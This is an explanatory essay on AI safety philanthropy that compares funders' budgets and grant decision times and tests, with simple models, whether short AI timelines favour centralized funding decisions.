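# Whether short AI timelines strengthen the case for centralized funding decisions

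## Who funds AI safety, and what "short timelines" and "centralized" mean

AI safety is research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. AI companies and government institutes do some of this work. Much of the rest depends on philanthropy from foundations, funds and wealthy individuals, which pays for independent research groups, think tanks, courses and the salaries of people entering the field. Grantmakers are the people who investigate these grants and recommend or approve them.

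Many of them believe that transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on the world are at least as large as those of the industrial revolution, may arrive within a few years. Some conclude that a few well-informed funders should allocate the money quickly and decisively, because slower processes with many participants would take too long. Critics reply that a single wrong bet does more harm when little time is left to correct it, and that many independent decision-makers can also act fast. Who is right depends partly on how concentrated the money already is, how soon transformative AI is likely to come, and what "centralized" means, since people use the word for at least four different arrangements.

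### Where the money comes from

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a running digest of the field's grantmaking organizations, compiled by one of the smaller funders on the list. The edition of November 1, 2026 has these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Formerly Open Philanthropy; Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz provide most of its money | 409 | 1,000 |
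| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with British and Swedish arms | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
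| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that also makes small, fast grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Grant program of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 |
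| Manifund | Open platform for public proposals | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, so Coefficient Giving's share is about 72% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. Economists who study competition summarize concentration by squaring each share, adding the squares, and dividing one by the sum. The result is the number of equal-sized funders that would make a field equally concentrated. For the thirteen funders listed, it is about 1.8 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026.

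These figures are imprecise, and several of those for 2026 are targets or guesses. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November 1. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving's expected share for 2026 would be 62%. Some money also appears twice, as when Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot or AISTOF makes grants through Manifund, though Manifund doubts that this changes the overall picture. The table leaves out both what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and gifts in kind, such as Nvidia's October pledge of computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research.

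Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on course for 2026. Manifund's higher 2025 figure, $409 million, is the sum of two public grant lists with a somewhat different scope. Using $351 million instead lowers Coefficient Giving's 2025 share from 72% to 69%, which hardly matters for the argument.

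The fall to about half in 2026 is more interesting because Coefficient Giving's budget more than doubled that year. On these numbers, everyone else's giving rose more than fivefold, from about $157 million to $852 million. Part of that increase is spurious, because Astralis was already making grants before 2026 but has no 2025 figure, and part comes from the OpenAI Foundation's arrival. In the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the compiler remarked that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been around for a long time. The growth so far comes mostly from established funders spending more.

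### How soon is "short"?

AI timelines are estimates of how long until transformative AI arrives. "Short" means within about five years, or by roughly the end of 2031. Forecasters rarely ask about transformative AI itself. They choose some related milestone that is easier to define, which is one reason their dates differ so much.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the early end of the range of forecasts. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median, the date by which he thinks this is as likely as not to happen, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group had shortened its forecasts slightly again. It estimated that events were moving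 at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, and that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if the pace held at 75%. The group's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but Kokotajlo's co-author Brendan Halstead thought that was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

However, an automated coder is a step toward transformative AI, and the August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. If governments or the companies themselves slow it down, the actual date would be later than forecast.

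Metaculus, a website that aggregates predictions from its users, has a question on when the first general AI system will be publicly announced. In late October 2026, the median of about 1,900 forecasters was November 2030, with the middle half of the distribution running from March 2028 to October 2036. A separate question about a "weakly general" system had a median of September 2027. In June, the median for the first general system had been February 2033, more than two years later than the October median.

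The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, using a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does happen, their median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median year of 2047.

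Different definitions explain some of this gap, but probably not twenty years of it. Another question in the same survey, about how large AI's impact will be by 2040, is closer to the idea of transformative AI. The experts put 24% on an impact comparable to that of agriculture and another 11% on one comparable to the rise of humans. Together, that is about a one-in-three chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's, which is a serious possibility but a much weaker forecast than "probably by 2031".

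The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours. A preview of an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 8, before the survey closed. But even if the panel's forecasts for software benchmarks are somewhat slow, it may still be right that the last occupations will take decades to automate. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts published by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

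The previous year, Coefficient Giving had set up a team under Claire Zabel to work out what to do if transformative AI comes within the next few years. It says its other AI teams hedge across different timelines, which means funding several approaches in parallel so that the failure of one does not decide the outcome.

The time left is more useful to a funder than a date of arrival. It is the months or years in which a particular grant can still affect the outcome. Suppose transformative AI is four years away and a new institute needs eighteen months to hire staff and settle on a plan. The institute then has two and a half useful years. If the decision time (the interval from application or first conversation to a funding decision) is six months, waiting uses up a fifth of that time. A grant to an established team that can start using the money next week has more time left under the same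 forecast.

### Four meanings of "centralized"

Funding is centralized when one or a few people or organizations decide where most of a field's money goes, and pluralistic when many do, each with their own judgment and budget. People also call a field centralized when it has few donors, when its money supports few approaches, or when its funders work closely together, but these conditions can occur separately.

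Funding can be centralized in the sense that it comes from few sources, and Coefficient Giving is the obvious example. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, of which a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. That means one couple supplied about four-fifths of the money. When funding is this concentrated, a donor's preferences can exclude a whole category of work. For example, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy may not be a good fit for Good Ventures. The essay acknowledges that the two organizations hold "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and asks for other funders who can correct their blind spots. The number of donors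 doesn't directly affect how quickly funding decisions are made, because a single donor can take a year to decide and a hundred donors can delegate to someone who decides in a day.

Funding can also be centralized in the sense that **few people have authority to decide**. This sense matters most for the argument from urgency, because the delay comes from getting deciders to agree. AISTOF, for example, has a staff of about one. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded it in 2023, and it has raised more than $30 million from several donors and made more than 150 grants. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people on its AI resilience team, which is expected to handle $250 million this year. Coefficient Giving is far more centralized than AISTOF as a source of money, but it has 43 grant staff on AI-focused teams, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from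 only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Those 43 people share one leadership and one main donor, so they are neither fully independent funders nor a single decider.

"Centralized" can also mean that few approaches get funded. Astera, a foundation outside Manifund's main table, mainly backs one organization, Simplex, in its AI safety giving. Coefficient Giving is at the other extreme despite its size. Its chief executive describes a diversified approach to AI giving, with no single theory of how to make AI go well. A single funder can therefore hedge across approaches, but it can't easily hedge against its own judgment, because every project in its portfolio has passed the same organization's tests. A mistake in those tests is a correlated error, meaning that it affects many grants at once.

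**Close coordination among deciders.** Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, brings several donors into one grant round. Tallinn, Moskovitz, two existing funds and some smaller donors put up money for the first round, and fifteen part-time evaluators advise on how to allocate it. The method is close to SFF's S-process, which combines several evaluators' rankings into one set of grants. Donors keep control of their own money, but they read the same applications and hear from the same evaluators. This saves applicants from writing a separate proposal for each donor, but a project the evaluators misjudge may lose several possible donors at once.

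SFF is among the most centralized funders in the field by its sources of money but among the least by the number of people choosing grants, so the first two senses can differ widely within one funder. Its main 2026 round had only two donors, Tallinn ($34.1 million) and Moskovitz ($29.0 million). Twelve recommenders worked on that round. Outside it, around forty people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for speculation grants, which are early grants that one person can approve alone and that a later round may repay. This resembles regranting, in which a donor gives budgets to chosen individuals who make grants on their own judgment.

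That delegation has limits. In October 2026 SFF withdrew one recommended grant after objecting to the recipient's public statements, and said that the donors would not pay the remainder, so the recommenders' choice still depended on the donors' consent. An earlier speculation grant to the same person had already gone out, so the speculator's decision was in effect final.

The opposite combination, many donors and few deciders, is just as common. Astralis pools money from well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and has a team of twelve. Longview mostly advises donors on grants, and the donors keep control of their money and can say no. Coefficient Giving works in a similar way with more than twenty individual donors, and would rather advise them than create pooled funds. It wants them to be independent, and having separate donors helps policy groups that need visibly different backers.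 But if most of those donors follow the same advice, they protect against error much less than twenty independent judgments would.

This difference is likely to matter more as new money arrives. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. It names Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation as the two organizations expected to be the main channels for the new giving. If that is right, AI safety could soon have many more donors but hardly any more people deciding where the money goes.

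## The argument from urgency, premise by premise

If new donors mostly follow existing advisers, a handful of people will go on deciding where most of the money goes. Someone who expects transformative AI within five years might think this is a good thing. At its strongest, the argument for that view has four premises:

1. Delay costs more when less time is left.
2. A few well-informed funders decide faster than pluralistic processes do.
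3. What those funders lose in accuracy is smaller than what they gain in speed.
4. No pluralistic arrangement is as fast.

Therefore, short timelines strengthen the case for centralized funding decisions.

The claim about speed is most plausible for very large grants. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. Matching that grant would take the entire budgets of 320 SFF speculation grantmakers, even at $500,000 each, and SFF has around forty.

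The claim about accuracy is harder to defend, but it has some merit. In a small field, people who have made grants for ten years may already know most of what wider consultation would reveal, and a funder who waits for general agreement may never back anything unusual. Cari Tuna made a related point in an interview with Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, describing the freedom to take risks under uncertainty as one of philanthropy's most underused advantages.

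The full argument is a reconstruction. Coefficient Giving asserts that the work is urgent and concludes that it should decide faster, not that fewer people should decide. *we need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong by someone who works on AI safety communications and policy, agrees about urgency but disagrees with most of the rest of the argument. It argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late, but also that good projects often wait three to six months for a decision and that small donors can move faster than large institutions. The essay is less confident about what existing funders do than about the case for giving early.

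*The Missing Piece*, an essay on AI strategy, comes closest to arguing from urgency to central control. It argues that the same effort at coordination achieves less as AI capabilities advance, more actors enter the field and the time to respond shrinks. This supports coordinating soon but doesn't justify letting a few people control the funding, and the essay itself favors coordination that draws on a diverse range of participants.

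None of these sources defends the claims that the loss of accuracy is small and that no pluralistic arrangement can keep up. Both claims are on the list because the conclusion doesn't follow without them.

### What "strengthen" means

If speed becomes more valuable as the time left shrinks, every funder has a reason to be faster, however many funders the field has. Short timelines strengthen the case for centralized funding only if its advantage over pluralistic funding grows as the time left shrinks.

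A simple model makes the condition precise. Assume that each grant pays for equally good work every month, from the decision until time runs out. Call the time left T, the centralized decision time c and the pluralistic decision time p. Centralized grants then have T − c useful months, and pluralistic grants have T − p. If an average month of work under centralized grants is worth a fraction q of a month under pluralistic grants, centralized funding does better when

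q × (T − c) > T − p, or equivalently q > (T − p) / (T − c).

The fraction on the right is the lowest relative quality at which centralized funding breaks even. One minus this fraction is the largest loss of quality that extra speed can make up for. The table applies this to a centralized process that takes one month and a pluralistic one with invented decision times.

| Pluralistic decision time | Loss that speed makes up for, two years left | Loss that speed makes up for, ten years left |
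|---|---|---|
| Six months | 22% | 4% |
| Two months | 4% | 1% |
| One month | 0% | 0% |

Shorter timelines strengthen the case for centralized funding if centralized grants take one month and pluralistic grants take six. With ten years left, centralized grants can be only 4% worse before their speed no longer makes up for it, and with two years left they can be 22% worse. But if both processes take one month, the time left doesn't affect the comparison, and if the pluralistic process is faster, shorter timelines strengthen the case for it instead. So the claim that no pluralistic process is as fast matters as much as the claim that delay is harmful, though people who argue from urgency rarely state the first claim explicitly.

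Urgency can strengthen the case for centralized funding without making it the better option. If centralized grants were 40% worse than pluralistic ones, a speed advantage that makes up for a 22% loss would not be enough. The model's fixed difference in quality is also doubtful, because a funder with little time left has less chance to notice and reverse a wrong decision. Urgency's effect is also conditional in a model by the economists Patrick Bolton and Joseph Farrell, where it favors central decisions when private information matters little.

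### Deciding faster and having fewer deciders

A funder convinced that delay is becoming more harmful can draw a weak conclusion, that funders should decide faster, or a strong one, that fewer people should decide. Coefficient Giving has drawn the weak one. In his letter for 2025, its chief executive describes giving more autonomy to staff lower in the organization and shortening investigations and approvals for lower-risk grants. Each grant needs fewer signatures, but authority within the organization has spread out as decisions have sped up. He also warns that "strategic" funders can come to think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost as subcontractors.

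In its appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving estimated that the grants it can recommend to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, partly because some work is a poor fit for that foundation. The estimate is the organization's own and predates the large budget increase of 2026. But if it is even roughly right, a donor with different constraints can add far more than the 4% gain the table shows for deciding a month sooner.

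Fewer deciders can also mean slower decisions. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. If proposals spend most of their wait in a queue for someone's attention, having fewer people to read them makes the queue longer, and some proposals are never read at all. Zabel (2025), who runs Coefficient Giving's team on short timelines and was well placed to know, wrote in *ClaireZabel's Quick takes* that promising opportunities were going unfunded by large funders and other small ones, for various reasons.

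### The cost of delay

A six-month delay takes up 25% of two years and 5% of ten, but it loses six months of work in both cases. The first premise, that the delay does more harm with two years left, is true only if additional work has diminishing returns, so that going from 18 months of research to 24 adds more than going from 114 to 120. That is usually a fair assumption, since people tend to do the most important things first. Even without diminishing returns, the share of time lost is the relevant figure for comparing two ways of funding, because a difference in quality affects all the work that a grant pays for.

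Set-up time makes the loss larger. Coefficient Giving argues that organizations need calendar time to expand, hire and plan, so money is worth more to them today than in two years. A bigger grant later can't fully make up for this, because a director who gets twice the budget a year late has still lost a year of hiring. With two years left instead of four, the new institute that needs eighteen months to get going would have only six useful months, and a six-month wait for a decision would use them up.

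An organization that keeps growing loses its most productive months when it starts late. If its output rises steadily from the day the money arrives, a six-month delay reduces its total work by 44% over two years and by about 10% over ten.

The calendar-time argument is only partly about AI timelines, however. Coefficient Giving makes it while discussing a possible wave of new philanthropy that it wants organizations to be ready for. That reason would apply even if transformative AI were thirty years away. Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* gives an example of the same reasoning. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor with $200,000 has decided to give at least half of it now. Giving the other $100,000 now as well raises this year's total from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, or about 9%. Holding it until next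 year raises that year's total by only 1%. Kaufman adds that Anthropic could fail or take a long time to go public, which would reduce the advantage of giving early.

Two years is also much longer than most decisions take. If a dollar that arrives two years late buys half as much, and its value falls by a constant percentage each month, then a dollar that arrives six months late buys 84% as much. Avoiding that 16% loss is worth some effort, but applying the two-year figure to a typical decision would overstate the loss from delay.

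In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) come closer to measuring how the harm from slowness depends on timelines. In their model, a single funder divides its spending between safety research and influence over AI developers. Both have diminishing returns, influence gets more expensive as competition grows, and unspent money earns interest. The chance that AGI goes well rises along an S-shaped curve with research and influence combined.

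Cook and Corlouer compared the best spending schedule with a steady 4% of capital a year. At medium difficulty, the best schedule did 39% better when the median date for AGI was 2030, 15% better for 2040 and 12% better for 2050. The best spending rate for the rest of the 2020s was about 30% of capital a year for the 2030 median, 12% for 2040 and 10% for 2050. Slow spending therefore falls much further short of the best schedule when timelines are short, which supports the first premise.

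The exact numbers deserve little trust. The simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* also favors faster spending when AGI is closer, but its best rate is only 5% a year even with a median date ten years away. One likely reason for the gap is that this model counts money left over after AGI arrives as valuable. In an earlier version that didn't, the best rate was far higher. The simpler model also assumes that money turns into research instantly, so the calendar-time argument doesn't apply in it. A reader of Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found it very counterintuitive that the heaviest spending started after the most likely year for AGI's arrival.

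Neither model bears on how many people should decide, since one assumes a single funder and the other that all donors decide together. A high yearly spending rate also doesn't require quick decisions. A funder can take six months over every grant and still spend 30% of its capital each year, as long as it investigates enough grants at once.

Cook and Corlouer also modeled a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns that AGI is close and starts spending its reserves. When the funder could spend 10% of its money in the six months after the alarm, the outcome was 36% better than with no alarm. A funder that takes six months to approve a grant would miss that window. Holding money back for a late emergency therefore makes sense only for a funder who can decide quickly, but the model doesn't specify how many people make the decision.

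Some delays matter because they miss a particular date. Eric Neyman, who encouraged AI safety donors to support Alex Bores's congressional campaign, estimated that gifts after December 31 would be almost half as effective as gifts made that month. For a donor in mid-December, a three-week delay mattered more than a six-month delay does for most research grants. But the deadline came from the campaign, so it would have been just as tight if nobody expected transformative AI before 2060.

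### The value of waiting

Waiting gives money time to grow and funders time to learn, but these benefits are smaller when timelines are short, which supports the first premise. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reports that the effective altruism community, a charitable movement that has provided much of AI safety's funding, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, resources multiply by 2.6 to 9.3 over ten years, but only by 1.2 to 1.6 over two.

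The value of waiting for information is more complicated. Replying to ScienceMon's *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), Jackson Wagner thought that much AI work is neglected today but that it's hard to tell which of it matters. He expected that once AI is transforming the economy, the priorities will be clearer and many more people will be working on them. Piper, writing for Vox about charity in general, thought that donors' need for time to learn was a reason to wait five years but not forty. If only five years remain, that wait would take up all of them.

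A shorter wait can still be worthwhile. Suppose a funder must choose between two research programs, only one of which will turn out to be useful. It has a 60% chance of choosing correctly today and would have an 80% chance after six months of investigation. With ten years left, deciding now yields an expected 72 months of useful work, and waiting yields about 91. With two years left, both options yield 14.4 months. With less than two years left, the funder should decide now. The investigation must also improve the odds enough to make up for the lost time. With two years left, a six-month investigation that raised the chance only to 70% would be a mistake.

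Short timelines may also make six months of investigation more informative, since more happens in each month. The Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved by more than two years between June and October 2026. A funder who spent those months studying a proposal would have finished with a different estimate of how long the project had to succeed. This helps only if it changes the funder's decision. Often the funder can avoid choosing between funding the project now and investigating first by paying for a few months of preparation and deciding on the rest later.

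Some projects lose little from a slow decision. A group with a year's funding can wait six months for a renewal if it isn't trying to expand. Multi-year grants put more groups in this position. Coefficient Giving's latest renewal for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, is $68 million over three years. Other projects would finish too late even with an instant decision. Forethought gives outreach to high school students as an example of work that is much less valuable if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 than if they do so by 2035. If a project takes longer to set up than the time left, another six months of delay makes no difference. The first premise therefore holds best for projects that can still succeed but have little time to spare.

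Forethought also expects talent to be scarcer than money on short timelines, since tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well when there is little time to start projects and train people. It concludes that researchers who can begin immediately have the most influence if AI comes soon, while funders have more if it takes somewhat longer. If people are the scarce resource, slow grant decisions are among the more harmful things a funder can do, because an experienced researcher who waits six months for an answer may spend that time on less useful work or take a job elsewhere.

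In March 2026 Coefficient Giving was willing to accept some delay. Its chief executive wrote that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because helping to create new organizations takes far more staff time per dollar at first but can bring larger benefits later. He preferred longer-term growth to moving money in 2026 if the two conflicted. That policy is sensible if 2028 is still early enough to matter, but much less so for someone who expects most of the important decisions to be made by then.

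Pressure to spend can lower a funder's standards in two ways. If money will be useless after a certain date, a funder should accept some projects it would otherwise reject as not quite good enough. But if it also judges projects less carefully, it can no longer tell a modestly useful project from a harmful one. In *the flood*, Leicht describes how this could go wrong in AI politics. He thinks well-spent political money could do a lot of good, but that too much of it, flowing too narrowly and visibly, galvanizes opponents and raises suspicion. That would also hurt other groups in the field, including ones that never took the money.

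Coefficient Giving says it puts impact ahead of moving money and expects to keep refusing many proposals, even good ones. In August 2026, it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, about as much as in all of 2025. Such a large increase could mean that good projects had been waiting for money or that the organization had become less selective. The total doesn't show which. The grants' results eventually might, but a new research organization could take years to produce them.

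## How fast large funders with few deciders act

A 2026 grant is the best evidence that a few well-informed funders can decide quickly. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. According to *Open Thread 451* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the institute hopes to have 10 to 30 mathematicians in the San Francisco Bay Area by January 2027 and 30 to 100 by that September. If Coefficient Giving had investigated for six months, the institute probably could not have met the January target.

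Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out its usual steps. An investigator talks to the potential grantee, writes a short memo for senior colleagues, and then investigates. The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time, or four to six months if the grant is complex or runs for several years. A fuller memo then goes to the investigator's manager and senior leadership, who often decide within one or two weeks. Finally, an outside partner, such as Good Ventures, does the legal checks and pays the grant.

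More than 99.5% of the grants that leadership approves are eventually paid, so approval is effectively the funding decision. In 2024 the median wait for payment after approval was 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits, 50 days for American universities and 76 days for universities elsewhere. Together, the steps from the start of the investigation to payment took roughly two to four months for an ordinary grant to an American nonprofit, and could take six months for one to a foreign university.

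With two years left, a centralized process that takes three months can make up for a 14% loss of quality compared with the six-month pluralistic process discussed earlier. The figure rises to 22% for a process that takes one month and 24% for one that takes 12 days. So the argument from urgency depends much more on whether ordinary grants now take one month or three than on how fast the fastest grant was. Coefficient Giving reports that it has shortened its investigations but gives no new typical length.

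The Tsimerman grant is also a favorable example, because the organization cut the most steps for grants clearly above its standard. A famous mathematician with an unusual plan is easier to put in that category than an unknown researcher, whose ability the organization has to investigate.

### Where the extra speed came from

In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving staff members George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate led a project to speed up the organization's grantmaking. More decisions now happen close to the grantmakers who know the case best. The technical AI safety team had tried something similar in 2025, when it changed the approval process for a large call for proposals. Its giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The new process doesn't explain all of the increase, since Coefficient Giving also thought that better AI models had made experimental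 safety research easier, which gave the team more to fund.

The organization also committed more than twice as much money to AI safety in August 2026 as in all of 2024. These are its own figures and they measure money promised, but they are good evidence that one large funder can speed up a great deal.

But the speed came from letting more people decide. Before the change, a grantmaker had to persuade a manager and senior leadership. Now one colleague is usually enough. Some senior staff also have a small pool of money for "discretionary" grants, which skip the standard approval process. Short approval chains are fast, and a field can have them with any number of funders. Twelve foundations that each had one investigator and one approver could decide as quickly as Coefficient Giving does, at least on grants they could afford.

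A defender of centralized funding could reply that one organization changed how more than half of the field's money is distributed in one spring. Twelve foundations would each have needed their own project to do the same, and some wouldn't have bothered. This is a real advantage, but when the main funder is slow, it delays most of the field's money. In his letter for 2025, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving acknowledged that the technical safety team had made a slow start before its growth that year.

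### Decision times at other funders

Several other funders also have few deciders, but their speed is harder to determine. AISTOF has the simplest structure, with a staff of about one. Manifund's profile, *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, describes a fund built for speed but gives no decision time. The fund has made more than 150 grants since 2023, or about one a week. This is indirect evidence of speed, because that pace leaves little room for three-month investigations unless many run at once. Most of the grants are probably small. The 46 that went through Manifund's platform average $100,000.

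Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes a private fund that can pay for urgent work and that supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, an average of two a month. Grants that need a donor's consent have an extra step. Before any money is sent, Longview examines the grantee's governance, confirms its registration and asks about coming changes in the organization. It then works with whatever arrangement the donor uses, such as a foundation or a donor-advised fund. These details don't show how long an applicant waits.

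The OpenAI Foundation's one dated example comes from a program outside AI safety. It launched the People-First AI Fund in September 2025 and ran an open call. That December, it awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organizations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Three months from launch to first awards is respectable for so many grantees. The Foundation has moved more slowly on AI resilience, the area that matters here. It announced $100 million for life sciences in April 2026, before Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* laid out the AI resilience program he heads. At the start of November, there was still no public list of grants from that program.

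Two other funders have published deadlines for their own decisions. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited proposals in autumn 2026 on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Astralis and its partner Macroscopic expected to give about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and to decide on each application within eight weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a grant program in 2025 that planned to make a first selection within two to four weeks. Selected applicants would then have about two weeks to write a full application, and the institute would decide within four weeks of receiving it.

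| Funder | Kind of grant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Tsimerman's institute | 12 days from first conversation to approval |
| Astralis Foundation | Call for proposals, 2026 | Up to 8 weeks from application to decision |
| AI Security Institute | Government program, 2025 | About 8 to 10 weeks from application to decision |
| Coefficient Giving | Standard grant | 1 to 3 months of investigation, then 1 to 2 weeks for approval |
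| OpenAI Foundation | Community grants, 2025 | About 3 months from launch of the fund to first awards |
| Coefficient Giving | Complex or multi-year grant | 4 to 6 months of investigation, then 1 to 2 weeks for approval |

The times are hard to compare exactly because they start and end at different points, and two of them are promises. Still, a three-stage government competition aims to be about as fast as the standard process of the field's largest private funder. Having few deciders makes it possible for a funder to decide in 12 days, but such funders don't necessarily decide that quickly as a rule.

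### Why proposals wait

The published times mostly leave out the period before anyone picks up a proposal, which can be the longest part of the wait. Suppose a funder can investigate 20 proposals a month and receives 25. After a year, 60 are waiting, so a new applicant waits three months before anyone opens the file, even if the investigation itself takes a week. Shorter investigations help because they let each grantmaker handle more proposals, but if applications keep growing faster than capacity, a queue will form again.

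Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its impact. When it advertised for AI grantmakers in May 2026, it expected each new hire to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. With one fewer grantmaker, much of that money would usually go unspent for another year. But the organization often ended hiring rounds with fewer people than planned, and it extended the May deadline because too few people had applied.

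A funder can also shorten its queue by closing applications. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited expressions of interest from individuals and organizations worldwide until January 25, 2026. The organization closed the call to free its staff for "active" grantmaking, in which they identify a gap in the field, plan an organization to fill it and recruit a founder. It would have preferred to have enough staff for both. The choice is reasonable if the most important projects don't exist yet, but it excludes people who would have applied, and average decision times don't count them.

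Some people in the field doubt that the shortage is this severe. SFF brings in temporary evaluators, who investigate for a month or two and direct millions of dollars to well-known groups. Coefficient Giving should be able to hire similar people if their work is good enough, and if it isn't, SFF's grants may be doing harm and someone should tell SFF.

Coefficient Giving's staff partly explain why a good organization may still lack money. It may want a wider mix of funders, its extra plans may fall below their standard, it may have found new uses for money since its last grant, or it may be waiting its turn for a review. The last two reasons come down to staff time, which it seems temporary help could fix. The staff also suggest that full-time grantmakers sometimes know something unfavorable about a grantee that a temporary evaluator doesn't. This may well be true, but then the quickest remedy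 would be to share the information with other funders, where confidentiality allows it.

The shortage affects more than one funder. Longview Philanthropy closed its public Emerging Challenges Fund, explaining that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained time and attention and that Longview's strength is advising major donors. Again, a funder with limited staff chose large sums over small ones. Wealthy donors get better service as a result, but small applicants have one fewer place to apply.

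### How fast a large funder can grow

Hiring is the obvious solution, but new staff take time to train and need managers. Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people in 2026 across all its causes. It also offers junior grantmaking places on its technical safety team through MATS, an AI safety training program (MATS, *Coefficient Giving*). These fellows help lead investigations and look for new organizations to start. People the funder hired straight from university have done well, but it can take on only so many before it needs more senior staff to supervise them.

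Coefficient Giving is also looking for more applicants through *Project Tailwind*, which calls for founders of ambitious safety organizations and adds talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for successful referrals. Initial funding is up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization. Many more people will help find candidates, but the same grantmakers will review them all, so the queue for review could get longer if the program works.

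One adviser to major donors, who also runs his own fund, doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving every year. He cites the Gates Foundation as a warning, since it took about 25 years to reach its current level. Coefficient Giving directed $1 billion across all causes in 2025. If that amount doubled every year, it would reach $4 billion in 2027 and $32 billion in 2030. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes a further $40 billion a year that depends on two stock market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes that Anthropic has now gone public, so some of this money may be close. Even if its giving doubled every year, Coefficient Giving couldn't handle $40 billion a year until 2031, when the period that counts as "short" is ending.

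Nobody expects Coefficient Giving to handle all of the money, much of which will go to other causes. The doubling limit is also too strict for part of an organization. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments slightly more than doubled in 2025 and are on course to nearly triple in 2026. In March, its chief executive still thought AI giving might not rise dramatically this year. If he couldn't foresee growth on that scale six months ahead, an outsider's rule of thumb like the doubling limit deserves only modest trust.

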